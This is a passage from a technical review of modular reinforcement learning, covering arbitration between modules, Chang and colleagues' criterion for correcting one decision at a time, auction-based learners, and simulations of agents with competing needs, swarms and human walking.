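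The argument of Bhat and colleagues applies to both methods. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that their method relaxes non-dictatorship if the arbitrator counts as a special module. GRACIAS relaxes it in the same way, and its arbitrator also has its own reward. This would be unacceptable in an election, but it is mostly sensible in a robot. Someone has to decide how much cleaning to give up to keep the battery charged, and the modules' preferences don't settle that, so the engineer specifies it in the arbitrator's reward.

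Simpkins and Isbell add that the other conditions will still hold, but this doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. The theorem rules out having all five at once, and an arbitrator that drops one may lose others as well. Suppose Arbi-Q puts module 1 in charge in some state and the robot goes left, while module 2 would go right. An engineer adds a third action that module 1 ranks first but that greatly reduces overall reward. The arbitrator learns to put module 2 in charge, and the robot goes right. Left is still available and neither module has changed its ranking of left and right, so independence of irrelevant alternatives is violated too.

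GRACIAS also gives up some scale invariance. Its weights multiply the modules' raw values, so a tenfold increase in module 2's rewards changes the robot's behaviour just as it does under plain summing, until the arbitrator learns to cut module 2's weight to a tenth. Arbi-Q does not need to relearn after a change of scale, but it does after a change in a module's behaviour. Its stored value for putting module 1 in charge of a state reflects what the old module 1 did there, so if an engineer swaps in a better module 1, the arbitrator may keep choosing other modules until it has tried the new one often enough.

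## Can one decision be corrected without disturbing the others?

Proofs about combining modules describe agents that have finished learning, but repair requires a trained agent to learn again after something changes. That new learning can alter decisions that were already correct. Chang and colleagues worked out which learning rules can limit a correction to the decision that needs it. They also found that a person can check whether a rule can do this by inspecting it, without training anything.

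A policy can be split into units smaller than a sub-policy, with one decision rule per action. Each rule takes the state and outputs a number for its own action. This number is a Q-value in methods like Q-learning and a probability in policy-gradient methods. A fixed selection step then picks an action from those numbers.

### A chain of three decisions

Suppose an agent has to take actions A, B and C in that order and receives a reward of 1 after C. It has learned the task fully, and there is no discounting, so A, B and C each have a Q-value of 1 in the state where the agent uses them. Every other action has a Q-value of 0.4. Then C stops working, and the episode A, B, C ends with no reward.

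A one-step update uses the temporal-difference error. For A and B, the reward is 0 as usual and the next state is still worth 1, so the error is $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$. For C, the episode ends with no reward, so the error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. A full-return update compares each Q-value with the total reward that followed the action. That total was 0 for all three, so each gets an error of −1.

If each update moves a Q-value halfway to its target, and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, two failed episodes have these effects:

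| | One-step: A | B | C | Full return: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After episode 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

C's lower value first affects B in the second episode, when the state after B is worth only 0.5 and B's error is $0 + 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. The one-step rule therefore isolates the correction within a single update, but not over several.

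The delay still helps. In the third episode, the one-step agent takes A and B as before but drops C, whose value of 0.25 is now below 0.4, and tries another action, D. Suppose D now works. Its value starts to climb, and although the earlier loss is still propagating back, B never falls below 0.575 and A never falls below about 0.68. Both stay above 0.4, so the agent keeps choosing them. The full-return agent's values for A, B and C are all 0.25 by the third episode, so it abandons all three and has to relearn A and B.

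The one-step rule passes reward information backwards slowly. If all Q-values start at 0, the first successful episode raises only C, and it takes three successes for any of the reward to reach A. A full-return update raises all three at once. So the one-step rule should do best when the agent has already learned a long sequence and only a late part of it has to change.

### What independence means

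To define independence, Chang and colleagues use algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, written $K$. Two objects are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other more briefly:

$$I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y) \approx 0$$

A rule and a lightly edited copy of it are strongly dependent, because the copy takes few extra words to describe once the rule has been described. Two networks with separately drawn random weights are independent. A system has static modularity if all its rules are independent at a fixed moment. An engineer can then change one rule without a matching change in another.

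This definition doesn't suit a learning agent very well. After millions of training steps, the rules for A and B have learned from the same rewards and work together, so they will share information. Dynamic modularity therefore looks at a single update. It takes the old rules $f^i$ and the episode $x^i$ as given, and requires that the new version of one rule contains no further information about the new version of another:

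$$I\big(f^{k,i+1} : f^{j,i+1} \mid x^i, f^i\big) \approx 0$$

Chang and colleagues prove that, at every update, one decision can be corrected without disturbing the others if and only if two conditions are met. The decision rules must be independent before training, which in practice means they share no weights. In each update, the corrections must also be independent of one another, given the episode and the old rules.

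Because $K$ cannot be computed in general, a test on a diagram replaces the second condition. The diagram is a causal graph of the learning algorithm, with a node for every quantity the algorithm uses and an arrow from each quantity to whatever the algorithm computes from it. With the episode and the old rules treated as known, the algorithm meets the modularity criterion if no remaining path connects one correction to another. In practice, one looks for an intermediate number that the algorithm calculates once and uses in two corrections, since that would connect them.

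The diagram test is more convincing than the theory behind it. An ordinary learning rule is a short, fixed program that calculates every correction from the episode and the old rules. Given these inputs, each correction has a very short description, so the corrections share almost no information under any such algorithm, including those that fail the test. Chang and colleagues rule this out by assuming faithfulness, which means that quantities are independent only where the graph shows no connection. Their main text and appendix also make conflicting assumptions about the length of the programs inside the learning rule. It seems safest to read the criterion as a claim about how an algorithm computes its corrections, and it is still useful when read that way.

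### Which learning rules pass

Policy-gradient methods fail because probabilities must sum to 1. The usual method gives each action $k$ a score $z_k$ and divides by a sum over all the actions:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

That sum enters every action's correction. Suppose the probabilities in the last state of the chain are 0.9 for C, 0.06 for D and 0.04 for E, and C turns out worse than usual by 1. If the agent stores the scores directly and $\eta$ is its learning rate, the update lowers C's score by $0.1\eta$, raises D's by $0.06\eta$ and raises E's by $0.04\eta$. Giving each action its own network doesn't remove the coupling, because the division by the sum comes after the networks. The correction to C is also proportional to $1 - p_C$, so at a probability of 0.99 it shrinks to $0.01\eta$. The score of a failing action that the agent almost always takes therefore falls very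 slowly.

Methods that use returns over several steps fail because the same sum of rewards goes into the corrections for A, B and C, as the right half of the table shows. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, normally has both problems.

One-step temporal-difference methods meet the criterion under two conditions. The first is that the episode contains no cycles. The only intermediate number in these methods' error is the best value in the next state, and each step normally has its own next state. If two steps lead into the same state, their corrections contain the same number and the criterion fails. The second condition is that the decision rules share no weights. Q-learning and Sarsa with lookup tables meet this condition because each action has its own column, but the deep Q-network does not because a single network computes all its Q-values. Chang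 and colleagues point out that giving each action its own network would fix this.

The same reasoning extends to whole modules, although Chang and colleagues did not test that case. In an agent that sums the Q-values of Sarsa modules, the modules' errors share only the robot's states and actions, which are part of the episode. If the modules have separate weights, updating one is independent of updating the other, even if a single network computes all of the battery module's values, so that its actions are not independent of each other. An engineer who wants to retrain one module needs only the independence between modules.

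PPO and GRPO, two common policy-gradient methods for training language models with rewards, fail the criterion. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, contrasts PPO, which assigns credit to each token (a word or piece of a word), with GRPO, which assigns the same credit to the whole response. The survey also covers TBRM, which is even further from allowing separate corrections because it trains on a single temporal-difference error for the entire response instead of one per token.

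### Letting actions bid for control

When Chang and colleagues published the criterion in 2021, they knew of only one existing neural-network method that met it, the cloned Vickrey society. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, starting from John Holland's 1985 bucket brigade, in which simple agents bid for the right to act and each winner pays the winner of the previous step. Eric Baum had observed in 1996 that the ideal bid is the optimal Q-value, but nobody had proved that such an economy would solve the overall task.

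In the society, every action has a bidder, a small network that takes the state and outputs a bid. The highest bid wins, and the agent takes that bidder's action. The winner pays the second-highest bid. It receives the reward from the environment plus the highest bid in the next state, as if it had sold that state to the next winner. If bidder $i$ wins at time $t$, its profit is

$$U_t^i = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_k b_{t+1}^k - \max_{j \neq i} b_t^j$$

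and all the losing bidders get 0. The payments are only numbers in the learning rule.

When the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what winning is worth to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which winning is worth 10 and the highest rival bid is 7. A bid of 10 wins at a price of 7 and makes a profit of 3. A bid of 12 makes the same profit, and a bid of 5 makes none. If winning is worth only 5, a bid of 8 wins at a price of 7 and loses 2. In the society, the value of winning is the Q-value of the action.

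"Cloned" means that every action has a second bidder with the same weights as the first. When both clones bid the same amount, the highest and second-highest bids are equal, so the price equals the winner's own bid and the profit becomes $r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_k b_{t+1}^k - b_t^i$. This is the one-step temporal-difference error, which is why the society passes the test.

Clones also keep the economy stable. Without them, a winner may bid far more than the state is worth and still pay only the low second bid, while the previous winner receives the inflated amount. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. A worse action can also keep winning. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one bidder, who bids 100, and 2 to another, who bids 0. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone.

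A 2020 experiment tested this on a row of six states, where the agent had 20 steps to reach the far end and collect a reward of 0.8. Some versions without clones learned bids close to zero. In a version that paid sellers more than it charged buyers, the bidder for moving left, away from the goal, outbid the one for moving right. The version with clones and balanced payments learned fastest, and its bids came closest to the true Q-values.

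Their proof shows that if every bidder bids its optimal Q-value, none can do better by changing its own bid. This doesn't guarantee that bidders that start from random weights will learn to bid this way. Each bidder learns with PPO, a policy-gradient method, but its probabilities are over the amounts it might bid, so they aren't normalised across actions. Each bidder learns only from its own profit on the current step.

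### Nine tasks with one changed decision

In 2021, Chang and colleagues tested whether passing the criterion makes relearning faster. Their environment works like a series of rooms, each with one key and six doors, A to F. The agent sees which room it is in and which key is there, then picks a door. The door that fits the key leads onwards, and any other door leaves the agent where it is. The only reward comes at the end.

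In one arrangement, the agent learns the sequence A-B-C. Each of three transfer tasks then changes a single decision, so the correct sequence becomes F-B-C, A-E-C or A-B-D. Two other arrangements mix a pair of two-step tasks that share either their first decision or their last. Each of these also has three transfer tasks, for a total of nine.

Chang and colleagues compared the society with ordinary PPO and with a factored PPO in which a separate network computes each action's score. They included the factored PPO to test whether separate networks alone could explain faster transfer. All three learners used the same PPO code and settings, with two hidden layers of 20 units per network. Each trained on the original task for ten million samples, about twice as many as it needed, and then continued on the transfer task from the learned weights. The researchers ran each experiment with ten seeds.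 A learner counted as recovered once its return stayed within 0.01 of the best possible for 30 rounds of 4,096 samples.

The society, PPO and factored PPO learned the original tasks at similar speeds, but the society recovered fastest in all nine transfer settings, and its runs varied less. The gap was widest when the correct sequence changed from A, B, C to A, B, D, where PPO needed 13.9 times as many samples as the society and factored PPO needed 6.1 times as many. In the three-step task, the gap was larger when the changed decision came later, as the chain example would suggest, because a change to the first decision leaves no earlier correct decisions to protect.

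The bids show a similar pattern. After the switch to A, B, D, the society's bid for C fell and its bid for D rose much sooner than the corresponding scores in factored PPO. Chang and colleagues note in a talk on the paper that the bids and scores for A and B, which were still the right choices, were disturbed in both agents. The society's bids recovered faster. In the chain example, too, the one-step agent's values for A and B dip, but not far enough to change its choices.

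Factored PPO is a good control, and it also removes an unfairness in network size, because it has one network per action, like the society, while ordinary PPO has one small network for everything. So the 6.1-fold gap is better evidence for separate corrections than the 13.9-fold one. But the society also differs from factored PPO in assigning credit one step at a time, not normalising across actions, and exploring by sampling bids instead of actions. The long initial training may also have left PPO's probabilities close to 1, where corrections are small. The comparison did not include a one-step Q-learner or Sarsa learner with one network per action, which would have shown whether the auction matters, or a one-step learner with a single shared network, which would have shown how much the shared weights matter.

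The theorem also covers these experiments less well than it appears to. It requires episodes without cycles, and Chang and colleagues treat cycles as exceptional. But in their environment, a wrong door leaves the agent where it was. If an agent reaches the last room and tries door C when the key fits D, it enters the same state twice, once through B and once by failing at C, and the corrections for B and C then share a number. They acknowledge that poor sequences can contain cycles although the best ones don't, but an agent goes through poor sequences after a change. The society's advantage is real, and the one-step error explains it well, but the experiments aren't a clean test of the theorem.

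### Going back to an old task

Repair also requires the agent to keep its existing abilities. Chang and colleagues tested this with two tasks that have no correct actions in common. The correct sequence is A then C in the first task and B then D in the second. The tasks have similar middle states, which differ in a bit that identifies the task. The agent learned the first task, then the second, and returned to the first.

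PPO needed more than ten times as many samples as the society to recover the first task, although both had originally learned it at about the same speed. Chang and colleagues suggest that learning B and D had significantly changed PPO's rules for A and C, which the second task did not use.

Factored PPO's result here differed from its result in the nine transfer settings. It was about as slow as ordinary PPO to move from the first task to the second, but it returned to the first as quickly as the society did. So in this test, separate weights seem to have been enough to preserve the old skill, while separate corrections helped the agent learn the new one. Chang and colleagues say there is still no theory of when each matters more. Engineers may be able to protect old behaviour by keeping modules in separate networks, even if a policy-gradient method trains them all.

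### From single actions to whole sub-policies

These results come from toy problems with at most three decisions in a sequence, six actions and states made of a few bits, and Chang and colleagues limit their conclusions to that setup. The society took about six hours to run ten million samples, twice as long as the PPO versions. It also needs a finite list of actions with one bidder each, so it can't directly set a continuous wheel speed. It could still serve as an arbitrator, because an arbitrator picks from a finite list of sub-policies.

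Chang and colleagues tested this in 2020. Their Two Rooms task has a red door, a green goal and a blue goal, and the agent has three pre-trained sub-policies, one for opening the door and one for reaching each goal. At first only the green goal gave a reward, and then only the blue goal did. They compared the society with a single PPO policy that picked among the same three sub-policies. The society adapted to the change significantly faster, and fewer of its weights changed, by smaller amounts. A PPO agent that chose basic movements instead of sub-policies never learned the task.

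This is closer to a modular robot, but the sub-policies did not change while the bidders learned when each should act. The society had also learned the original task faster, unlike in the later door experiments, so its advantage may not be specific to adaptation. Chang and colleagues call the weight changes suggestive and leave a fuller analysis to later work.

A one-step error may also penalize the wrong module. If docking fails because the carrying module left the robot in a bad state, the docking module gets the first penalty and the carrying module gets its share in later episodes. Finding the faulty module in a larger system therefore takes other methods.

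### Auctions among language models

The most direct extension, *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), uses the auction but does not test the criterion. It replaces the actions with language-model agents that pass a task along, each buying it from the one before. The language models are frozen, and only a small bidding network for each agent learns. The network's estimate of a task's value comes from the next buyer's payment minus the agent's running cost, so credit still moves back one step at a time.

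Gemp and colleagues replaced the exact clones with competitors that do similar jobs with different costs or prompts. With exact clones, the winner pays the full value of a task and makes no profit, so agents with different owners would have no reason to take part. This isn't a problem for a robot that contains all its own bidders. Gemp and colleagues also made the winner pay its own bid, so each bidder has to learn how far below its true value it can bid and still win.

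The auction worked quite well as an arbitrator. In a test where agents search separate collections of documents and one of them writes the answer, the auction succeeded on 73.4% of tasks. A single controller using the same small model succeeded on 48.4%, and one using a larger model on 78.8%, at about ten times the auction's total cost. The learning method mattered a great deal. With PPO bidders, the auction's success rate fell to 40.0%, below the small controller's. On competition mathematics problems, the auction got 74.8% right, against 72.6% for a controller prompted to decide when more work was needed.

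None of these tests changed one agent to see whether the others kept their skills, but one shows how local credit can have wide effects. Gemp and colleagues built a network of simulated translators in which, for example, going from French to English through Spanish costs 2 cents and the direct route costs 50. With only one translator per link, the sole buyer of a text bid almost nothing for it. The translators before it could no longer cover their costs and dropped out, although nothing was wrong with their translations. Their exit left other buyers without rivals, and the whole network failed. Adding competing translators with slightly different costs restored it. With two translators per link, only two of the four bidding methods worked, while all four worked with four per link.

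## Simulations of agents with several needs at once

The door-and-key experiments changed one decision in a sequence. A household robot also has needs that compete at every step, because a move towards the charger is often a move away from the dirt. In simulations of such agents, a team of modules that each serve one need tends to beat a single learner that tries to satisfy them all. Part of that advantage may come from the reward the experimenters gave the single learner.

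### Four levels to keep steady

Animals hold their temperature, water and blood sugar near fixed values, which biologists call homeostasis. Zack Dulberg and three colleagues simulated this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent moves around a grid with four overlaid resources, which could stand for food, water, salt and warmth. Each resource is richest at one corner of a square ten cells wide and fades out within a few cells. The agent starts in the middle. It sees only the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, senses its four internal levels, and absorbs the resources in each cell it enters.

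All four levels start at 0.5, have a set point of 5 and fall by 0.004 per step, so an agent that stays with the food loses one unit of water every 250 steps. The agent has one uninterrupted run of 30,000 steps, so it has to learn while its levels are falling.

The reward follows a rule from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. A quantity $D$, the drive, measures how far the levels $h_i$ are from their set points $h_i^*$, and the reward is the amount by which a step reduces it. With the exponents that Dulberg and colleagues chose, the monolithic agent's reward is

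$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}), \qquad D(H_t) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^4}$$

Each module uses the same formula with only its own level in the sum, so its drive is simply the squared distance from its set point. The four modules' rewards do not add up to the monolithic agent's reward, because the square root covers the whole sum. The formula gives very different rewards for the same improvement:

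| Change in one level | The other three levels | Module's reward | Monolithic agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 below to 3 below | All at their set points | 7 | 7 |
| From 4 below to 3 below | All 4 below | 7 | 2.9 |
| From 1 below to the set point | One is 4 below | 1 | 0.03 |
| From 1 below to the set point | One is 15 above | 1 | 0.002 |

The monolithic agent receives almost no reward for a small improvement in one level while any other is far from its set point. That may be a sensible priority for an animal, but it means the two agents were learning different objectives. Dulberg and colleagues scored both on a third measure, the total distance of the four levels from their set points.

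In other respects, the comparison was fair to the monolithic agent. It had one network with 1,024 units per hidden layer, and the modular agent had four networks with 500 units per hidden layer, so each agent had about 1.09 million weights in total. Both saw the same input, stored the same amount of experience and made one learning update per step. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 for both agents because it worked best for the monolithic agent in tests with 50 runs per setting.

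The monolithic agent learned the task, reaching each of a range of set points by the end of training. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a single agent also learned to balance two resources. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites Dulberg's simulations as evidence for keeping objectives separate, but points out that a fixed drive function turns several needs into one number. The simulations are therefore evidence about how fast and how reliably an agent learns to balance its needs, but they don't show that a single reward cannot express those needs.

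### Learning speed and a stuck level

The modular agent brought its levels to a steady state sooner than the monolithic agent, which overshot the set points. One reason may be that the modular agent gets four reward numbers per step, so it can learn which level improved, while the monolithic agent gets only their combined effect. A single network with four sets of outputs, one per need, could learn from the same four numbers. Dulberg and colleagues did not test one, so their experiment can't show whether the modular agent settled sooner because of its separate networks or its more detailed feedback.

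The setup also suited a summing arbitrator. All four needs had the same starting level, set point and rate of decline, so the modules' rewards were on the same scale and equal weights were appropriate. The low discount factor helped too, because it shrinks the overestimate that comes from summing Q-learning values. For the robot stuck in the doorway, a discount factor of 0.5 would lower the total for waiting from 1.8 to 1.0, no better than moving.

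In a second test, Dulberg and colleagues ran each agent 50 times, fixing the fourth level at 20 from halfway through each run. Neither agent had experienced such a value before. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the monolithic agent's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover.

Two explanations fit this result, and only the first concerns modularity. The first is that the modules for the other three levels can learn to ignore the fourth, which never affects their reward, while a monolithic agent's values depend on all four, so an impossible reading for one level distorts all of its choices. The second is that the stuck level also changes the monolithic agent's reward. By the formula, a deviation of 15 makes the drive about 225, and bringing another level back from 1 below its set point then earns 0.002 instead of 1. Unless the experimenters dropped the stuck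 level from the sum, the monolithic agent had almost no incentive to regulate the other levels. Training it on the plain sum of the modules' rewards would have separated the two explanations, because a stuck level cancels out of that sum. Without such a control, the test is weak evidence that modules make an agent more robust.

### One module's goal as another's exploration

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value can settle on the first decent option it finds. The usual remedy is to start with random actions and gradually reduce the randomness. Dulberg and colleagues lowered the chance of a random move from 1 to 0.01 over periods ranging from a single step to 10,000 steps. The monolithic agent kept improving as the period got longer. The modular agent did about equally well with every period, and with a single step it matched or beat the best monolithic agents.

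Simulations suggest that the modules explore for one another. Suppose a home robot's floor module has found a dirty corner and would keep cleaning there. As the battery runs down, the battery module's values for heading to the charger grow until they outweigh the floor module's values for staying. The robot crosses the hall, and the floor module encounters dirt it would not have reached by following its own values. Although the robot made the trip by exploiting what the battery module had learned, the floor module can learn from it too, because Q-learning is off-policy.

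Trips like this can be much more useful than random moves. A hundred random steps typically take an agent only about ten cells from where it started, because most of them cancel out. An agent pursuing another module's goal can get that far in ten steps. This explanation is weaker at the very beginning, when no module has found anything and the networks' preferences are arbitrary.

The 2022 paper presents this mechanism as a hypothesis. The performance curves are consistent with it, but also with other explanations for why the monolithic agent needs more random moves. A direct test would record where each agent goes and check whether modules learn most from the steps that other modules chose.

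*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by the same four researchers, again compared modular agents with monolithic ones that used a single aggregate measure of success, this time in a variety of environments, including some that changed over time. The modular agents explored without imposed randomness, coped better with the changes, and kept their levels under control as the number of conflicting needs grew. Supporting analyses suggested that the last two advantages came from the built-in exploration and a more efficient representation.

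Efficient representation means that each module has less to learn, as in the bunny world, and this advantage grows with every added need. If each need's level could take ten values, a single table covering four needs would have 10,000 entries, and one covering eight would have 100 million. Modules with separate tables would need 40 and 80 entries in total. Neural networks don't need an entry for every combination, so the reduction is smaller in practice, but a monolithic agent still has to learn how all the levels interact.

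The form of the aggregate reward also matters here. Under the 2022 formula, when every level is 4 below its set point, a monolithic agent that raises one level by a unit gets a reward of 7 with one need, 2.9 with four and 2.0 with eight. A module gets 7 in each case. The monolithic agent would get a smaller reward for the same improvement with every added need, and a reward that combined the needs differently might scale better.

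Other work shows that a single learner can also explore or adapt well. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that a purely greedy agent learned to explore when its environment had recurring structure and the agent had a memory. Both of Dulberg's agents lacked memory. In a simulation from *The pursuit of happiness*, food on a 7 × 7 grid moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. A single learner rewarded only for eating collected 840 units on average. When its reward also depended on its prior expectations and on comparisons, it collected 2,846, more than three times as much. The researchers tuned both learners, so the comparison is fair.

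Dulberg's strongest result is that a modular agent needs little imposed exploration. The researchers tuned the monolithic agent, matched the network sizes and tried a wide range of exploration periods. They tested only exploration by random moves, though, and a monolithic agent with a better exploration method might perform as well.

### Specialised parts that share one reward

Giving both agents the same reward removes the main doubt about Dulberg's comparison. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, did this with modules that each handle a different computation for the same goal. They used a virtual-reality task that macaques had also learned. A target appears on the ground for 0.3 seconds, and the agent must steer to the remembered spot and stop within 65 cm of it. There are no landmarks, so the agent must work out its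 position from its movements and the apparent motion of the ground.

Each agent had two networks, an actor that steered and a critic that estimated Q-values and trained the actor. A "holistic" network computed everything in one module with memory. A modular network had two modules. The first, with memory, estimated where the agent was (its belief), and the second, without memory, turned the belief into a movement or a value. In the modular critic, only the second module received the current action, so the first could not compute the action's value.

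Agents with modular critics learned faster and more consistently over eight seeds. The researchers then froze all the weights and made the joystick 1.5 or 2 times as sensitive, so an agent that repeated its old movements would overshoot. In another test, they pushed the agents off course. When the joystick changed, the fully modular agent had the smallest errors, which were comparable to the monkeys'. Agents with modular critics also coped better with the pushes.

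The modular agent did better partly because it learned to rely more on its view of its own motion, which was more reliable during training than its prediction from its last command. The holistic agent relied more on the prediction, which is out of date as soon as the joystick changes. After ten times as much training, the holistic agent had learned the right weighting but still generalised worse.

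Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki varied the degree of specialisation, which is the best feature of their study. They combined five critics with three actors, all with a similar number of weights. One critic had the same two modules as the best critic, but both received the current action, so either could compute the value. It did no better than the holistic critic. The benefit therefore came from restricting what each module could compute, not just from having two modules.

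The researchers designed the modules around the known structure of the task, so the approach depends on knowing the right restriction in advance. They acknowledge that no architecture is best for every task. When they made the view of the agent's motion far noisier than in training, the holistic agent did better than the modular one, because it already relied on prediction. Both modules learned from the same error signal, so the results support the claim about generalising to new conditions but provide little evidence about repairing one part alone.

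In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, Staples (2026) also studied competing needs, using an agent that looks for food in a two-dimensional world while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator. The modular controller has separate parts for sensing, heading, memory and overall command, and four local controllers called stabilise, avoid, approach and explore. A learned arbitrator weights the four local controllers and blends their proposed movements. All agents had the same reward, trained with PPO for 75 updates (about 307,000 steps), and were similar in size (476,063 weights for the modular agent, 464,133 and 438,021 for the other two).

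The modular agent had the best average return over six seeds:

| Controller | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, insect-inspired | −2,799 | 964 |
| Single network with memory | −3,778 | 628 |
| Single network without memory | −4,728 | 772 |

The network without memory is a poor baseline because its training broke down. PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update, and 97% of this network's updates hit the limit, against about 2% for the other two. The comparison with the memory network is more useful, but a significance test (Welch's t-test) on the figures in the table gives a p-value of about 0.07. With only six runs each, the gap could be due to chance.

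All three agents also performed very badly. An agent that reached the food without meeting the predator would score close to +10. An agent loses at least 25 points for each step within the predator's reach, so a return of −2,799 means the best agent spent roughly 100 of an episode's 256 steps there. In a three-seed experiment on the same task, the modular agent scored −515 and the memory network −987. Staples does not explain why these scores are so much better, and the difference between the two experiments is larger than the gap between the architectures. Staples does not report tuning any agent's settings, and did not remove parts of the controller one at a time to see which helped.

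Staples also found that the arbitrator learned to give nearly all the weight to one local controller at a time. The training objective included a term that rewards this concentration, so the arbitrator would probably have learned it whether or not it helped the agent. The results are a reason to run a larger experiment, with longer training and more seeds, but they don't establish that modules handle competing needs better.

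### Small memories in a robot swarm

Many swarm robots have only a few kilobytes of memory, so a modular agent is useful even if it performs only as well as a larger learner. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, Shtossel and Kaminka (2026) simulated robots that carry pucks to a base while avoiding one another. Each robot has eight sensors facing different directions, and each sensor detects whether another robot is close. A single learner has to store values for $2^8 = 256$ combinations of readings, while one learner per sensor requires only 16 states in total. If each sensor also detected which way the other robot was heading, the single learner would need about 43 million states and the modular one 72.

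Each of the eight modules here represents a direction, and they all receive the same reward. Whenever another robot comes too close, every module recommends a direction of travel. Modules whose sensors are clear recommend their own direction, and the rest recommend the one they have learned. A fixed procedure, the "council", turns the recommendations into probabilities and draws one direction.

Shtossel and Kaminka ran simulations in three arenas with 4 to 36 robots and 20 seeds. In the first arena, all methods, including random choice, did about equally well with up to twelve robots. From 28 robots, the learner with the full 256 states did better than the others, while the modular method did about as well as the dynamic window, a standard collision-avoidance rule without learning. In the second, the modular method beat the full-state learner at low density but lost ground as the arena filled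 up. In the third, which had two bases, the modular method did better than random choice but worse than the fixed rule.

The modular method also kept its performance when Shtossel and Kaminka replaced a reward designed to match the swarm's interest with a simpler selfish one, while the full-state learner got much worse. They say they have no explanation, but the way the council chooses among recommendations may explain the result. The council is meant to favour compromises by giving some weight to neighbouring directions, but with the published settings that extra weight is practically zero, so it in effect picks one of the eight recommendations at random. If only the front sensor detects a robot, seven of the eight are fixed, and the robot follows one of those seven most of the time. Learning therefore has little influence when few robots are nearby, and changing the reward has little effect.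 With more robots around, more of the recommendations are learned.

The memory saving is certain because it follows from arithmetic. In the simulations, it reduced performance only slightly in sparse swarms and more in crowded ones. The simulations provide no evidence that the modules learn better than a single learner with enough memory or outperform a good fixed rule.

### Modules fitted to people walking

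Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) asked in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* whether a modular agent can describe how people balance several goals. Twenty-five people wearing headsets walked through a virtual room with a path on the floor, twelve targets and twelve obstacles. The researchers asked them only to follow the path, to follow it and avoid obstacles, to follow it and collect targets, or to do all three. The participants received no money or points for these tasks.

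The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the rewards that would explain the walking. Their model has one module each for the path, the targets and the obstacles. Each module has a reward $r$ and its own discount $\gamma$, and an object at distance $d$ contributes $r\gamma^d$ to the value of a direction. The model adds up these contributions and favours the direction with the highest total.

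In the condition with all three goals, the average estimated value was about 0.18 for a target, with a discount of 0.77, and −0.42 for an obstacle, with a discount of 0.68. Suppose one direction brings the walker within two steps of a target and one step of an obstacle, and another brings the walker within three steps of each. Ignoring the path, the first direction is worth $0.18 \times 0.77^2 - 0.42 \times 0.68 \approx -0.18$ and the second about −0.05. The model therefore favours the second direction, which leaves the walker farther from both the target and the obstacle.

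Zhang, Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to three of each person's four walks in each condition and predicted the fourth, in which the objects were in different places. The model's directions differed from the person's by 18 to 28 degrees on average, depending on the condition. A non-modular model was off by 51 to 60 degrees, and a random direction would be off by 90. The estimates also carried over between conditions. Combining the estimates from the obstacle and target conditions gave 0.177 for targets and 0.415 for obstacles, very close to the 0.180 and 0.422 estimated when people did everything at once.

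However, the non-modular model was a weak baseline. It had to estimate rewards over a very large set of states from around 300 observed steps, with a fixed discount, while the modular model had to estimate only six numbers. Much of the modular model's accuracy also comes from its three modules, which the researchers chose by hand. When they replaced the estimated rewards with 1 or −1 for each relevant module and fitted only the discounts, the errors were about the same in two conditions and two to three degrees larger in the other two.

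The researchers varied the instructions but could not vary how people's decisions were organised, so the evidence on modularity is observational. The study supports a modular model as a compact description of walking that predicts new routes well. It cannot show that people have separate modules, because a single evaluation of the whole scene could produce much the same routes. It also does not compare modular and monolithic learning, because the people already knew how to walk, follow a path and avoid obstacles.

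## Transfer experiments: reusing modules on new tasks and robots

In the walking study, the values estimated from single-goal walks also fitted walks with several goals. Advocates of modular agents hope that learned skills will similarly carry over to new tasks. Experiments can test whether an agent succeeds zero-shot on a new combination of skills, learns a new task faster, and forgets less of its old tasks.

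An agent can have one of these benefits without the others. For example, an agent that trains a new network from scratch for every task and stores them all avoids forgetting without reusing anything it has learned.

Reusable modules are also hard to train. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a "chicken and egg" problem in which the agent has to learn the modules and how to combine them at the same time, and every change to one disturbs the other. Designers usually avoid this by specifying part of the solution themselves, such as which module handles which job, and this help may explain some of the gains.

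### Pairing a robot part with a task part

Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, gave each robot arm and each task its own module. For robot $r$ and task $k$, the average motor command is

$$f_r\big(g_k(o_{\text{task}}),\ o_{\text{robot}}\big)$$

The task module $g_k$ receives task information, such as a camera image and the position of the gripper. The robot module $f_r$ receives the task module's output together with the arm's joint angles and velocities. Training, rather than a designer, determines what the numbers passed between the two modules mean.

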